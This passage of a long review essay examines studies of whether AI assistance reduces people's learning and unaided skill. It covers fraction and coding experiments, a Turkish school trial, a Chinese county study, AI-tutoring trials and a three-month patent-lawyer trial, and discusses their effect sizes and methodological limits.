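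The Othello result may only mean that nobody learned much, since the beginners played just one ending and didn't find out until afterwards which moves were good. The logic puzzles were a better test of whether AI reduces learning, because people who practised them alone almost doubled their speed. The Othello players who had used AI felt more successful in the unaided games than the others did, even though they played no better.

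### Knowing less or trying less?

People can do badly on a test because they have learned less or because they don't try as hard. This distinction matters most for *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), which reports three experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. The participants worked on fractions and reading questions, skills most adults learned at school, so the experiments measured how a quarter of an hour of AI help affects an existing skill more than how people acquire a new one.

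In the first experiment, people solved 12 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with each problem and its solution, so they could get the answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. The AI group solved 57 per cent of these, compared with 74 per cent for the group that had worked alone.

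Some of that gap was probably an artefact of who was excluded. Liu and colleagues left out anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to exclude people who couldn't do fractions. But people with AI could pass by asking it for the answers. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only six of the 191 with it, so most weak participants in the AI group stayed in the study while most of those in the other group were removed.

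The researchers recognised the problem and repeated the experiment with 667 people, excluding people based on three easy problems that everyone did before the AI appeared. They also gave the group without AI a sidebar of worked examples and removed it when the other group lost the AI, in case losing a sidebar was distracting. The gap shrank, with the AI group scoring 71 per cent against 77 per cent for the other group, an effect size of 0.20. This is the better estimate for fractions. In the third experiment, people who had answered five reading questions with AI got 76 per cent of the next three right, compared with 89 per cent for those who had worked alone.

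Participants earned nothing extra for correct answers, and they could skip any problem without penalty. Someone who had spent ten minutes getting instant answers might reasonably decide not to bother with three more fraction problems. The published averages can be used to estimate roughly how much of each gap came from skipped questions and how much from wrong answers.

| Test questions after the AI was gone | Solved | Skipped | Wrong |
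|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment: had used AI | 57% | 20% | 23% |
| Fractions, first experiment: had worked alone | 74% | 11% | 15% |
| Fractions, replication: had used AI | 71% | 10% | 19% |
| Fractions, replication: had worked alone | 77% | 7% | 16% |
| Reading: had used AI | 76% | 8% | 16% |
| Reading: had worked alone | 89% | 1% | 10% |

About half of each gap comes from extra skipping, although in the replication the difference in skipping could be chance. The other half comes from extra wrong answers, some of which may also reflect people not trying very hard. Liu and colleagues believe that AI changes people's sense of how long a task should take, so working alone feels like more effort than before. If that change lasts, it is harmful in itself, because people who give up sooner practise less. But the researchers tested people immediately, so they don't know whether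 it lasts even until the next day. Employees also have stronger reasons to persist than participants paid a flat fee of about three dollars.

Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, did pay for good work, and found no loss of learning. They asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to answer an email from an imaginary boss about a business with a problem, such as a cafeteria. To find the cause, they had to read a report containing text, a chart and a table. About half had an AI assistant that ran on GPT-4.1. Participants could earn up to the equivalent of about $18, depending on how well they did the task and how well they answered some questions afterwards without AI.

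AI made the emails much better, with an effect size of 1.24 for less-educated participants and 0.83 for more-educated ones. In the unaided part, participants explained the root of the problem to the boss, who had supposedly not read the email yet, and answered two multiple-choice questions. Less-educated participants who had used AI did better on this part than those who had not, with an effect size of 0.17. For the more-educated participants, the difference was 0.07, which could be chance. If the two scales are roughly comparable, the less-educated group's advantage without AI was about a seventh of their gain with it.

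The gain that Cruces and colleagues found probably came from asking about the same business case again. Someone who had read the AI's correct diagnosis could repeat it, whereas someone who had worked alone and got it wrong could not. The whole gain came from the question about the root cause, and AI made no difference to the multiple-choice answers. Cruces and colleagues call the effect carry-over and avoid the word "learning", because nobody had to diagnose a second business. A less likely explanation is that people kept up their effort because they were paid for results. Wu and colleagues also paid for correct answers, and the people who had had cheap help still ended up slower than the other two groups.

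The researchers also estimate that 13 per cent of the group without AI used it anyway, judging by who left the page and came back with a sudden block of text. Such cheating makes the two groups more alike, which tends to hide any effect in either direction. It is common in online studies. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35 per cent of the group without AI used it.

### Understanding what the AI made

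In many jobs, workers need to understand what they have just produced, whether or not they have learned a general skill. A programmer will have to fix the program later, and a lawyer will have to defend the contract. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of understanding with 54 computer science students, who built a web page for a game like noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board.

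Half of the students used a coding agent, which edited their files directly. The other half used a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1. There was no group without AI, partly because the researchers expected people to use it even if told not to, so the experiment can't show how either tool compares with working without AI.

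The students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements. They then answered 12 questions about their own code without looking at it, and did worse overall. But the size of the gap depended heavily on the type of question:

| Type of question about one's own code | Agent | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
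| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74% | 75% |

The first gap is the largest but the least worrying, because people naturally recognise what they typed themselves. The agent users scored only slightly above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The gap in knowing what a piece of code was for is more serious. The groups did equally well at predicting the effect of a change, which is the closest of these tasks to maintaining a program. Balepur and colleagues suggest that those questions may have been too easy, or that people can work out how a web page behaves without knowing its code.

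The students then had 20 minutes to add features to their game, such as a reset button and a new way to win, with only the restricted chatbot to help. The two groups did about equally well. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that the agent users gained about 18 percentage points from starting with better code and lost about 20 from understanding it less. That breakdown is less certain than the overall result because the researchers randomly assigned the tools but not the students' understanding.

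A teacher or employer who looked only at the finished web pages would have missed all this. Students with the chatbot built better pages if they already knew more about web programming. For students with the agent, prior knowledge made no clear difference to the page, but it still predicted who understood it. These students resemble the two doctoral students Karamanis invented, whose department could not tell them apart by their papers.

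Unlike the agent users, who came away knowing less about their code, the Argentine participants came away knowing more about their case. One possible reason is that they had less to read. The AI's diagnosis of a cafeteria's problem fits into a sentence or two, whereas the agent users ended up with about 125 lines of game logic on average. One student said, "I didn't have to think at all," and several agent users said they had felt no need to look at the code because they could see that the page worked.

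### Asking for answers, asking for explanations

The averages in these experiments include people who used AI in very different ways. Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of their participants and sorted 24 members of the AI group into six patterns of AI use.

| How the person used the AI | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
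| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code alone | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 33 per cent on the quiz. The 12 in the last three averaged about 69 per cent, slightly more than the group that had no AI. This suggests that people can use AI and still learn if they ask for explanations, but each pattern contains only two to seven people. Nobody assigned them to these patterns either, so the developers who asked about concepts may have been more curious, or may have known more about this kind of programming to begin with.

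Liu and colleagues found the same contrast among many more people. In their replication, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had mainly used the AI to get answers. When they later worked without it, these people solved 65 per cent of the problems. The 27 per cent who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, about the same as the group that never had AI. The groups had not differed significantly on the easy problems they did before the AI was available.

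The remaining 12 per cent of the AI group said they had not used it, and most of them had never sent it a message. They solved 89 per cent of the later problems, 12 percentage points more than the group without AI, who had also practised alone. The AI can hardly have caused this difference, since they did not use it. Most likely they were better at fractions or more willing to work, and three easy problems were not enough to reveal it. If such differences can produce a 12-point gap, they could also produce the 11-point gap between those who asked for hints and those who asked for answers.

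The Othello transcripts suggest how the difference might arise if it is real. One player's first message was "where?!" and the next four were all "now?", in a conversation that lasted 68 seconds. The player won that game but then averaged only 24 of the 64 discs without the assistant. Another player proposed a move because it would gain the most pieces. The assistant warned that it would let the opponent take a corner. The player objected that this was impossible, not having realised that diagonals count. The assistant could correct this only because the player had explained the reasoning behind the move. That player averaged 36 discs without the assistant, which tied for the best result in the study.

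Among all the Othello players with AI, those who explained their own thinking more often did better alone, with a correlation of 0.36 on a scale from −1 to 1. Those who asked for the next move more often did better while they had the AI (0.38) but worse alone (−0.22). Li and colleagues also measured skill before the AI was available, by asking players how good they were and checking their first move. Adjusting for these measures didn't change the results, but the measures barely predicted how well anyone played, so the players who explained themselves may simply have been more attentive.

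Time spent thinking shows a similar pattern. Among people in Argentina who asked the AI for a lot of help, those who spent more time than the median on the task wrote emails that were as good as those of people who spent less. But they did much better on the unaided questions afterwards, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread). In the logic puzzles, the share of time that people spent working before they first asked for help predicted how much they improved, though the estimate is only just distinguishable from zero. The number of requests did not predict improvement once the researchers accounted for initial ability.

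These studies all point the same way, but in each of them people chose how to use the AI, so the results may reflect good learners choosing to work in this way. A better test would randomly assign some people to get answers and others to get explanations, or make everyone attempt the problem before the AI replies. Wu and colleagues came closest by randomly assigning the price of help. The group that had to pay more asked for help about half as often and ended up as fast as people who had received none. That is encouraging, but the result comes from 39 people and a helper that gave no explanations.

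Even if explanations protect learning, people may not ask for them. The students in Balepur and colleagues' study said they understood their code less well with the agent, but still preferred it. One of the Othello players asked the assistant mainly about general principles, lost badly in the game played with AI help, and then tied for the best score without it. This player complained that the assistant was "not helpful".

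### What can one session show?

All of these researchers tested people soon after the work, usually within minutes. Early results can be misleading. In Rohrer and Taylor's experiment with the volumes of solids, the students who did better during practice did far worse a week later. Immediate tests could underestimate the harm from AI if people remember longest what they struggled to work out. They could also overestimate it if people who miss a concept pick it up the next time they need it.

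The tests also provide little evidence about tacit knowledge. Shen and Tamkin asked mostly about explicit knowledge that a developer could look up in Trio's documentation. Debugging, playing Othello and solving puzzles are closer to skills that people learn by doing, but nobody develops an expert's judgement in an hour. The patent attorneys at SLW described needing a few hundred rounds of drafting and criticism. None of the experiments tested whether a person could tell that a case was unusual or that the standard method didn't apply. Inferring worse judgement years later from a lower quiz score requires assuming that people who gain less explicit knowledge also gain less tacit knowledge. This is plausible, because both depend on paying attention to the work. But judgement also comes from seeing many cases, and someone who works faster with AI might see more of them.

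Goedecke argues that programmers who learn 75 per cent as much from each task with AI learn just as much overall if they do a third more tasks. A rough calculation from Shen and Tamkin's figures suggests that people who had AI write all the code would not save enough time to catch up. They scored 39 per cent on the quiz, about 60 per cent of what the group without AI scored, so they would need to do about 67 per cent more tasks. They finished in 19.5 minutes instead of 25, which leaves time for only 28 per cent more. This assumes that everyone started with no knowledge of Trio and that each new task teaches as much as the last. On the same assumptions, people who asked only about concepts would learn more than the group without AI in the same time, since they scored about as well and finished sooner.

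The saving could be much larger on real projects, where an agent may finish in minutes what would take a programmer all day. Goedecke still suspects that nothing quite replaces working through code by hand. He suggests that engineers may have to set aside time for it, perhaps a fifth of the week, much as doctors take courses. Because software companies pay for working code, engineers may not do this unless their employers give them the time.

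The participants also had less reason to learn than most employees. Shen and Tamkin paid them a flat $150 and told them to work as fast as they could. They knew a quiz was coming but had no reason to expect to use Trio again. An engineer who will depend on a library for the next year has more reason to learn how it works, though many employees also have managers who want the work finished quickly.

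Goedecke also objects that GPT-4o was already dated when Shen and Tamkin used it. The newest model in any of these experiments was GPT-5.5, in the Othello study. But more accurate answers would probably not have changed the results much. Liu and colleagues gave their AI assistants the correct answers, as did Li and colleagues. Wu and colleagues' helper was always right, and GPT-4o could already write complete solutions to both Trio tasks.

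Newer systems are a greater concern because they leave people with less to do. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more than chatbots do, because chatbot users still have to work out what to ask. Some of their participants spent several minutes on a single question. In Balepur and colleagues' study, students each sent about 12 messages to the restricted chatbot while building their game, and about six to the agent. Nearly four-fifths of the messages to the agent just copied the assignment's requirements.

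## Do the effects hold in schools and universities?

Someone who learns little from one assignment can still pick up the material later, from a teacher, a textbook or the next assignment. The fourth premise of the claim is that this other learning does not make up for the loss. Hour-long experiments can't test that premise. Schools and universities are better places to test it because they teach the same people for months and regularly examine them without help.

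### An open chatbot and a guided tutor

The best-known school experiment is closer to the single-session studies than its setting suggests, because it tested students straight after they practised rather than weeks later. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (published in a journal in 2025 under a slightly different title) reports the experiment, which Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute maths sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised it, and then they took an exam with books and laptops closed. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

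The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to practise in one of three ways. Some students had only their textbook and notes. Others also had an open chatbot, which worked much like ChatGPT and ran on GPT-4. The rest had a guided tutor, which used the same model with much longer instructions. The scores below for the two AI groups are adjusted for earlier grades and a few other differences.

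| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes only | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Open chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Guided tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

Practice scores were 48 per cent higher with the open chatbot than with the textbook, and 127 per cent higher with the guided tutor. On the exam, students who had used the open chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had used the textbook. The gap was 5.4 points out of 100, or an effect size of about 0.2, and Liu and colleagues' replication with fractions found the same effect size. The guided tutor made no significant difference to exam scores. That estimate is fairly precise, with a 95 per cent interval from about three points worse to two points better.

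For each problem, teachers gave the guided tutor the correct solution, a list of common mistakes and advice on how to respond to them. Its instructions were to ask what the student had tried before helping, to start with as little information as possible and never to give the full solution. One problem asked for the line through the point (−2, 3) that is parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The open chatbot would typically solve it for the student. The guided tutor was instructed to ask first what the student knew about the slopes of parallel lines, and to warn anyone who thought the slope was 2.

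The tutor therefore differed from the chatbot both in holding back answers and in having the correct ones. When the researchers asked the open chatbot "What is the answer?", the students' most common message, it was correct only 51 per cent of the time. Bastani and colleagues think copying explains the harm better than students being misled by these mistakes. On problems where the chatbot tended to reason wrongly, its users did much worse in practice but not clearly worse on the matching exam problems. They also repeated its arithmetic errors about as readily as its logical errors, although they knew enough to catch the arithmetic ones.

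Students with the open chatbot did not realize they had learned less, and those with the tutor wrongly thought they had done significantly better than they would have without it. This bears on the fourth premise, because students who don't know they have missed something have little reason to go back and learn it. One of the researchers, Alp Sungu, told Tech & Learning that he had expected the guided tutor to beat the textbook, but students who used the tutor learned no more than those with the textbook, even though their practice scores more than doubled.

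A university trial left more time between the practice and the test. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 75 students on a mathematical proof course to get early access to AI help with two homework assignments, and 78 others to get it later. Homework scores rose by about 2.6 points. On the next midterm, which everyone took without AI, the early group averaged 70.0 and the others 71.5. That difference could easily be chance, so the trial gives no clear evidence that the AI help raised or lowered exam scores.

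### Pooling the programming studies

A *meta-analysis* combines the results of many studies into a weighted average. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) does this for 23 programming studies from 2022 to 2025. Some measured how much programmers produced with AI, and others how well students did in exams after learning with it.

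AI raised productivity moderately on average (g = 0.33, 95 per cent interval 0.09 to 0.58). The effect was large in laboratory experiments (0.73), small and uncertain in companies (0.19), and practically zero in open-source software projects (0.01). Laboratory tasks are short and self-contained, whereas real projects involve old code, colleagues and quality checks. The studies least likely to be biased also found smaller gains, though that difference could be due to chance.

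These figures are weak evidence about today's tools, because nine of the 11 productivity estimates for which Maier and colleagues name the underlying model involve GPT-3.5 or an older model. They do show that a large gain on a laboratory task may not carry over to real work, and laboratory findings about lost learning may not either.

The learning half of the analysis covers ten studies with 1,069 participants, from middle school to university. Overall, students who had learned with AI did slightly better in exams (g = 0.14), but the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.47. Whether the AI group could still use AI in the exam explained almost half of the variation between studies. The effect was 0.76 in the three studies that allowed it, which would put the average AI user ahead of about 78 per cent of the other students, and −0.06 in the seven that did not.

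The −0.06 is the relevant figure for skill formation, because the 0.76 measures how well people perform with AI assistance, not how much they learn. The 0.76 is also unreliable, since Maier and colleagues rated the risk of bias in all three studies as high or critical.

The estimate of −0.06 has an interval from −0.36 to 0.24, so it doesn't show that AI makes no difference to learning. If exam marks had a standard deviation of 15 points, the low end would mean that learning with AI lowers the average student's mark by 5.4 points, and the high end would mean that it adds 3.6. Either change could move a student up or down a grade. The interval includes a loss of 0.2, like the one in Turkey, as well as a gain of 0.2. The studies do make it unlikely that AI reduces learning on these courses, on average, by as much as the 0.74 that Shen and Tamkin found among developers learning a new library.

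The average also hides differences between courses. A rough calculation from Maier and colleagues' figures suggests that the true effect on unaided exams lies between about −0.4 and 0.3 in two-thirds of cases, so AI may have helped students on some courses and harmed them on others. The reported evidence isn't enough to tell which, because neither course length, the students' level nor the programming language explained the differences. It is also unclear how many of the ten studies were randomised, because Maier and colleagues describe four as experiments but assess six with a checklist meant for randomised trials.

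A meta-analysis of 51 ChatGPT studies reported a far more favourable estimate, a gain of 0.867, which circulated widely before the journal retracted the paper. An education researcher quoted by Futurism said many people on social media took the analysis as gold-standard evidence. Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* (2026) reports that two critics, Ingebrigtsen and Lukic, found discrepancies in the number of studies, a failure to weight the studies properly, and a headline figure that did not match the analysis's chart.

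### Maths homework since ChatGPT

Randomised studies are short because few schools would let researchers control their students' use of AI for years. Longer-term evidence has to come from students who chose for themselves whether to use AI, which makes it harder to tell what AI caused. To address this, *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of maths question on ALEKS, an online platform with more than four million students a year. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds. Graph problems are much harder to answer this way because the student has to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen.

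The researchers analysed 3.2 million records from 2015 to 2025 and found that after ChatGPT appeared, students spent less time on word problems but not on graph problems. Over the next eleven quarters, the time college students spent learning to solve word problems fell by 27 per cent relative to graph problems. The fall was 31 per cent in high school and 9 per cent in middle school, with no detectable change among ten- and eleven-year-olds, who do less work unsupervised. This pattern fits chatbot use, because the time spent on both kinds of problem should have fallen if students had simply become hastier or the platform had changed.

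The same company runs a placement test that over 400 American colleges use to decide which maths course a new student may take. Students take it either under supervision or at home. After ChatGPT's release, students at home began to answer word problems faster, relative to graph problems. Supervised students did not, so students had probably not become quicker at word problems in general.

Rismanchian and colleagues measured learning with the one question in 30 that the software chooses without regard to a student's earlier answers. Students had usually taken the test once already and could then study on the platform. Under supervision, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25 per cent relative to graph problems over the eleven quarters. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so a 25 per cent fall in the odds means a smaller fall in correct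 answers. If 60 per cent of students used to answer correctly, about 53 per cent would do so now. At home, the odds rose by 85 per cent, which would raise the same 60 per cent to about 74 per cent.

The fall under supervision and the rise without it could have separate causes, although Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI use can explain both together. Chatbot use during the test at home would explain the rise, and anything that has made word problems harder for recent students, such as weaker reading after pandemic school closures, could explain the fall. The evidence for the fall is also weak, because it comes from 6,698 answers and its interval runs from a 44 per cent drop in the odds to a 2 per cent drop. The researchers could not see who used AI, and their data on study time and on test results come from different groups of students. Four of the five researchers work for the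 company that owns ALEKS.

There is strong evidence that students now spend less time on problems a chatbot can do, but weaker evidence that they know less as a result. The range of problems chatbots can do is also growing, since newer systems can read graphs and operate a web browser.

### Thirty months in a Chinese county

The longest study of individual students reports much greater harm. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) uses 30 months of homework and exam records for 26,811 students aged roughly 12 to 18 in one county in central China. In June 2025 the researchers asked the students when they had first used generative AI. About 80 per cent had used it by then, up from almost none in 2022. The researchers compared the change in each user's scores after the month of first use with the change in scores among students who had never used it.

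Within six months of students starting to use AI, their homework scores rose by 18 per cent and the time they spent on an assignment fell from 64 minutes to 45, but their scores in monthly closed-book exams fell by 20 per cent. Entrance exam scores fell more slowly, but after about two years they were down by 24 per cent for high school and 18 per cent for university. Entrance exams cover several years of material, so students who had started using AI a few months earlier had learned most of it without AI.

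This is the most direct test of the fourth premise so far. If the estimates are right, the students did not catch up, even though they still had lessons, textbooks and teachers, and had a strong reason to catch up because the entrance exam alone decides who gets into university.

The size of the effect calls for caution. Monthly exam scores fell by 1.4 standard deviations, which would put the average user behind about 92 per cent of non-users. Strömberg and colleagues explain that averaging over many subjects makes the spread between students look small, and that the effect is about half as large within a single subject. They also point out that the fall of 20 per cent is close to the 17 per cent in Turkey. But the fall in Turkey was only 0.2 standard deviations, so even the halved Chinese figure is more than three times as large.

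Other explanations are hard to find. Before the users started using AI, their scores matched those of the non-users and followed the same trend. Students might start using AI when they fall ill or lose interest, but only five non-users in the sample ever had a comparable drop within six months. The start dates are less reliable, because students had to recall when they began. Some may have picked the month their schoolwork changed, which would make AI look more closely tied to the change than it was.

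How students used AI seems to have mattered a great deal. About 81 per cent of users finished their homework faster than the quickest non-users, got marks in line with what the AI systems could achieve, and then did badly in exams. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users had similar exam scores to them. These users had not been better students beforehand, but they may have been more determined to learn. The same may be true of the people in the hour-long experiments who asked for explanations.

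### Trials in which AI tutoring worked

Several randomised trials have found that students learn more with AI, but the meaning of that result depends on what the comparison group did. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) makes this point about fact-checking tools. Practising with AI may teach people more than not practising at all, but less than practising without the same tool.

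*AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2024) compared an AI tutor with active-learning classes at Harvard, a more demanding test than a comparison with ordinary lectures. Over two consecutive weeks, 194 physics students learned about surface tension and fluid flow, each studying one topic with the tutor and the other in class. According to KQED, students in class first worked on problems with their peers while the lecturer gave feedback, and explanations came after some trial and error. The tutor used the same problems and the lecturer's own feedback notes, and it encouraged students to try for themselves before it revealed an answer. Students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time.

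The trial shows that a carefully built AI tutor can teach a new topic better than a good class. It does not test whether students lose anything when AI does their practice for them, because the tutor was designed to make them practise. A tutor can also respond to each student at their own pace, which a lecturer with a full room cannot do.

The comparison was easier to beat in a World Bank trial in Nigeria by De Simone and colleagues (2025). *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) describes it as after-school tutoring in which teachers guided students' use of AI. Scores rose, but the comparison group had no after-school sessions, so the gain reflects extra hours and a teacher's attention as well as the AI. Knowing that the whole package works is still useful, especially where the alternative is no tutoring. But the Nigerian students were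 not giving up practice in exchange for AI help, as students who already do their own homework would be.

In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) gave 274 people maths problems with hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no hints. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group with no hints. The two hint groups did not differ significantly from each other, so the trial does not show that ChatGPT's hints were better.

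Contractor and Reyes's own experiment is the best evidence that an ordinary chatbot can help students learn. They gave 210 students at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to learn about one topic (gene editing, blockchains or carbon capture) and write an essay on it. Half could use ChatGPT and the other half could use Google. Both groups also had Wikipedia, the college library and a short introductory text. Students with ChatGPT scored 0.25 standard deviations higher on a test taken without it, and 0.27 higher on a longer test a week later. Few other trials have checked whether gains last even a week.

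These students mostly used ChatGPT to learn. In the AI group, 44 per cent had it explain difficult ideas and only 16 per cent had it draft text. They spent 10 per cent less time writing and more time reading and looking things up. The test was on the topic rather than on writing, and students could win money by doing well in the tests. However, students who had used ChatGPT broke the rules more often during the test, which may have inflated their scores.

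The largest of these trials gave the most modest result. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues added an AI tutor to maths practice software. More than 6,000 middle-school students in Tennessee took part, according to FutureEd's *Students Slow Down, Learn More With an AI Tutor*. The comparison group practised fractions with the same software but no AI, so this trial comes closer than the others to isolating the AI's effect. Half of the students in each group also had to get three questions in a row right before moving on.

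Students worked more slowly with the tutor and attempted fewer questions, but they got more of them right. The tutor helped most after a mistake, when students needed fewer further attempts to reach a correct answer. On a later test, students who had both the tutor and the three-in-a-row rule showed the clearest gains, but these were only marginally significant. The rule alone did not improve later scores.

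### When does AI teach?

In these studies, AI helped learning most when students still had to practice what the test would measure. At Middlebury, AI did some of the writing, which left students more time for the topic. In Tennessee and at Harvard, students attempted the problems themselves and got help when they made mistakes. In Turkey, students with the open chatbot could have it solve the same problems that the exam would set.

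In Turkey, GPT-4 did harm with one set of instructions and none with another, so the same model can be a good tutor if given the right instructions. But students there did not choose the guided version themselves, and the evidence from China suggests that most teenagers, given the choice, will take the answers. Their incentives often encourage this. In the Turkish school, marks for the practice problems counted towards the final grade, so students who copied from the chatbot gained immediately. A school could remove this incentive by giving marks only for supervised work, though students would then have less reason to do the homework.

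The fourth premise is therefore not true of AI in general, since teachers can use it to provide the practice and feedback that would otherwise disappear. It may well be true of schools that leave students to use AI as they like. The randomised trials that found benefits followed students for only days or weeks, while the studies that followed students for years found losses but did not assign anyone to use AI. No trial has yet given some students a guided AI tutor for two years and compared their unaided exam results with those of students who did the same work without AI.

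## Do workers who use AI for months become more skilled or less?

Employees have more reason to learn from AI's work than people in an hour-long experiment, but often less time to study it. It is hard to tell which matters more, because most workplace studies measure only what people produce while they have the AI. A few also measure what workers can do without it.

### Three months of patent drafting

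*Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports the most careful of these studies, a randomised trial with 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms. Two-thirds of the lawyers got an AI drafting assistant for three months, and the rest worked without it until the trial ended. The trial tested the judgement of junior and senior lawyers.

The assistant was InFlow, an unreleased writing tool from Google Labs. In *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과*, a detailed Korean summary of the paper, Park (2026) reports that lawyers could select a sentence and tell InFlow how to change it, or have it insert text to fit the context. They could also ask it to criticise a draft as an editor, an expert or an ordinary reader would, or to look for inconsistencies under rules they set.

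About ten days into the trial, and again after about 90, the lawyers received an inventor's notes and drawings for an imaginary invention. They had to write a description and five to seven dependent claims, which add detail to a broader claim. Only the AI group could use AI. Attorneys from a separate firm graded the drafts without knowing who had used AI. They judged whether a court would enforce the patent, whether the draft described the invention accurately, whether the wording was broad enough to be useful, and how complete and clear the draft was.

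On day 90 the lawyers took another test, and none of them could use AI. Each had to *redline* a patent draft full of mistakes (mark corrections and comments on the document itself) and list its main strengths and weaknesses. Some of the mistakes were matters of style, but others could ruin a patent. For example, patent lawyers avoid words like "must" and "essential" because they can narrow what the patent protects.

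| Test | Who could use AI | Lawyers tested (without / with access to AI) | Effect of access, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting, day 10 | AI group | 35 / 70 | +0.34 |
| Drafting, day 90 | AI group | 31 / 67 | +0.38 |
| Redlining, day 90: seven or more years' experience | Nobody | 22 / 45 | +0.45 |
| Redlining, day 90: under seven years' experience | Nobody | 7 / 17 | No average gain |

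AI improved the juniors' drafts more than the seniors', but only the seniors did better on average at redlining. Autor told Lichtenberg that AI is "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer" (*The economist behind the ‘China shock’ tackles Gen Z’s AI paradox*, 2026).

The juniors did not get worse on average. The trial compared them with juniors who did patent work without the assistant for the same three months and presumably learned something from it. "No average gain" therefore means that AI added nothing to what juniors normally learn, not that they stopped learning.

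Even this is very uncertain, because only 24 juniors took the redlining test, seven in one group and 17 in the other. Based on those group sizes alone, and assuming scores vary equally in both groups, a rough 95 per cent interval would extend about 0.9 standard deviations either way. The true effect on juniors could therefore be a gain twice as large as the seniors', or an equally large loss. The seniors' own gain of 0.45 has a margin of about 0.5, calculated the same way, though Autor and colleagues may have narrowed it by adjusting for differences between the lawyers. The difference between the effects on juniors and seniors has a margin of about one standard deviation, so the evidence for Autor's description of AI as a skill-disequalizer is weak.

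A larger trial of the same length could still miss a serious problem. If juniors normally improve by 0.1 standard deviations in three months and AI halves this, the two groups would end up only 0.05 standard deviations apart. Researchers would need more than 6,000 lawyers in each group to have a good chance of detecting that difference. But if the same loss recurred every three months, it would add up to 1.4 standard deviations over seven years, the experience a lawyer needs to count as senior in this trial.

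The average may also hide different effects on different people. In Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?*, the juniors who had used AI got more strong scores and more low scores than those who had not. Perhaps some studied the assistant's suggestions and others just accepted them. Similarly, the Chinese students' exam results depended on how much time they still spent on homework. But seven people are too few to show how much juniors' scores normally vary. The graders also agreed only moderately, with correlations between 0.47 and 0.59, so some of the variation comes from differences in grading.

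### What did the lawyers get better at?

The seniors' gain is surprisingly large. These lawyers had at least seven years' experience, yet three months with AI seems to have improved their unaided redlining by more than AI improved the average draft. They may have learned to spot the typical faults of AI-written text, which is a narrower skill than legal judgement. The AI group had spent three months reading such text, and the faulty draft in the redlining test was also AI-generated. This skill would be useful in a firm where AI writes the first draft, but it might not help them review a colleague's work.

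They may also have practised criticism more. InFlow could comment on a draft from several points of view, and deciding which comments to accept is similar to redlining. An experienced lawyer would be better at judging which ones were worth accepting.

The trial did not test how well the lawyers could draft without AI after three months of using it. If a lawyer became better at correcting claims but worse at writing them, the trial would have recorded only the improvement. This matters because the patent attorneys at SLW say they acquired their judgement by drafting.

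The original plan would have answered more of these questions. Autor (2025), in *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, registered a trial in which up to 350 lawyers would redline drafts at the start and again after three months. The first test would have let the researchers measure how much each lawyer improved, which usually gives a more precise estimate than comparing final scores. A second part would have compared real patents that the firms drafted for Google before and after they got the tool.

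The registration also says that the AI group was twice as large as the other partly because lawyers were hard to recruit and partly because of Google's "product user acquisition goals". Splitting the lawyers evenly would have helped a little, but the main problem is that so few juniors took the final test.

According to Lichtenberg, Google conducted the trial and paid its direct costs, and all six of Autor's co-authors work there. A committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Autor is a professor, decided that the university was not engaged in the research. Google describes the paper as independent research that Autor did during a fellowship at the company. The 11 firms draft patents for Google and chose which of their lawyers to put forward, so the participants may have been more enthusiastic about AI than most.

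Google's commercial interest does not obviously explain the results. The graders worked for another firm and did not know who had used AI, and finding that juniors learned nothing extra from a drafting tool does little to help Google sell it. About a third of the lawyers dropped out before the redlining test, but the share was almost the same in both groups.

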